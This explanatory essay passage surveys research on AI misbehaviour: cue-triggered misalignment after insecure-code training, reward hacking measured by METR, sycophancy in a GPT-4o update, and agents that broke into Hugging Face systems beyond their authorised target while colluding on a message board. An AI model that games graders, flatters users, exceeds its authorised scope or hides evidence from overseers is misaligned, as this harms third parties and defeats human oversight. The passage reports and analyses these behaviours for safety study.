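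### Bad behaviour that waits for a cue

Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the misalignment can persist in particular situations despite harmless data. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, asked the models eight general questions 100 times each, and averaged the results over at least three separately trained copies.

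| Insecure code in the training data | Prompt | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | Ordinary question | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| 20% | Question with a coding template | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Question with a coding template | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The template only told the model to write its answer as Python text. Even after training on insecure code was followed by 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, the model still gave misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

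Treating training examples as evidence about the speaker explains this fairly well. A speaker who was malicious about everything would have given bad answers in the harmless examples too, so those examples count against that explanation. A speaker who is malicious only about a particular topic, such as code or fish, fits all the data. This makes it hard to judge a system by its typical outputs, because thousands of good answers to ordinary questions don't show how it answers other kinds of questions.

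In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result from more realistic training, in which models that learned to cheat in the company's own reinforcement-learning tasks became misaligned more widely. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further training on human feedback left a model misaligned in some contexts and well behaved in others. Anthropic has since used a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the model is told during training that the cheating is allowed. Marks and colleagues compare it with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Dubiński and colleagues found that this method prevents general misalignment, but that cues can still trigger misaligned behavior, sometimes even a prompt that means the opposite of the one used in training. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that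 included reasoning.

Wang and colleagues found milder effects from reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's grader without doing what the task intended. In their tests, training that led to reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment. So learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned, and nobody has yet worked out when it does.

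### Imperfect scores in practice

The best-known case of a flawed score changing a widely used assistant came in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The model didn't need to plan any of this, because training raised a score that people gave partly for being pleased. The result was the kind of decline in quality that over-optimisation curves describe. It also fits the character theory, since the flatterer is a familiar type of person.

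Agents often cheat more deliberately. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, reports how often OpenAI's o3 reward hacked on two sets of tasks. On the first, a broad collection, METR detected reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs and warned that it might have missed some. On the second, where agents do AI research engineering, it was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30 percent of runs or more. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run.

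METR suggested several reasons for the difference. On the research tasks, the model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to get around and may have given the model the idea. Those tasks may also have been harder, which, by the earlier arithmetic, would lead to more cheating, but the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The software that ran the agents also differed.

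A year later, cheating was common enough to make a standard measurement nearly meaningless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different answers depending on how it counted attempts to exploit the test or break its rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
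|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measure of what the model can do. It normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so this rule may underestimate the model's ability. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, and METR said it did not change any of its conclusions in response.

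### Whether the cheating is growing

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. This is consistent with cheating becoming more common as models improve or train for longer, but it doesn't establish a trend, because METR ranked the model without giving a percentage and the 2025 figures for o3 came from particular sets of tasks. METR also notes that prompts and exact task wording can change how often a model cheats. The rate can also rise because evaluators detect more of the cheating, or because better models find opportunities that weaker ones missed.

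A falling rate of misbehaviour would also be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. If later models showed much less bad behaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. Measuring the real trend would require giving each new model the same tasks and instructions, using a stable method of detecting cheats, and including some tasks on which the researchers already know every way to cheat.

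### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack were after

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Almost all the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent were GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' written reasoning to find out why they did it, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

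The investigators had an AI system label the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the test's scorer (its source code or how it worked) and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Agents could have several reasons, but for about 60 the main one was understanding the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

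The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into by the permitted method, so many of the agents had an impossible task. These agents looked widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI wasn't using an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject improper solutions, but the agents believed it was and spent much of their effort trying to get past it.

The agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. The investigators ran automated checks on 10 to 30 transcripts and saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of the job. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but gave the impossible task and its peers' participation as reasons to continue. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack joined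 in. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

Agents occasionally held back. One declined to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another asked its peers whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering. More surprisingly, many agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Simple score-maximisers wouldn't be expected to do that, although one researcher told the investigators that the agents had trained to collaborate in certain cases.

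OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and the investigators obtained the transcripts of about 1,200 because those agents had used the message board. The 90 percent figure therefore applies to agents that had already found many others cheating, and is weak evidence of how often an agent working alone would attack an outside company. The investigation did not cover whether the episode was part of a wider pattern or how training produced the behaviour. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and found that it often accepted an agent's own point of view uncritically.

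### An outside grader and an agent's own values

Cheating a grader is a different failure from the one Soares described. When a classifier labels a picture of static as a remote control, its concept of a remote control is wrong. The agents in July apparently understood what the user had authorised, even while they worked very hard for a passing score, and they did not mistake a break-in for a proper solution. The optimists in the older debate were right about the understanding, but the agents' conduct supports the pessimists' warning that understanding needn't govern what a system does.

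Turner compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard with a child who wants to work hard. The agents are more like the first child. Reward hacking is evidence that training on graded tasks can produce something like the first child's motivation, at least when the agent can't succeed honestly. Turner never claimed that training always produces agents like the second child, and reward hacking doesn't count against his claim that an agent won't try to deceive its own sense of what is good.

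Like the AI in Byrnes's diamond example, an agent that values passing has no need to deceive itself, since cheating successfully gives it what it values. The failure is no less dangerous for people, because a very capable system could do great harm to secure even something as ordinary as a passing grade. But that harm would come from caring about the wrong thing, so giving the agent a more accurate concept of the user's wishes wouldn't remove it.

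The misbehaviour so far has mostly had motives that people recognise, such as passing a test, pleasing someone or helping the group, as Carlsmith observed in 2025. This is evidence that training builds on human concepts, though investigators are also best at noticing motives they recognise. A useful experiment would give agents the same impossible tasks with and without a grader, and tell them truthfully whether they were being graded. If they stopped cheating when ungraded, they probably cared about the grade. If they continued, the habit would have spread beyond the grade that first rewarded it.

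Language models also have adversarial examples. Researchers have used gradient-based searches to find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues think such strings exploit faults in how the model portrays the assistant, much as a drunk author might write a character badly. But researchers, not the models, ran those searches, as they did for the optimised images. In the cheating that METR and the Hugging Face investigators describe, the agents were searching for ways past a grader. Neither report describes an agent searching for the input that would most strongly activate its own values.
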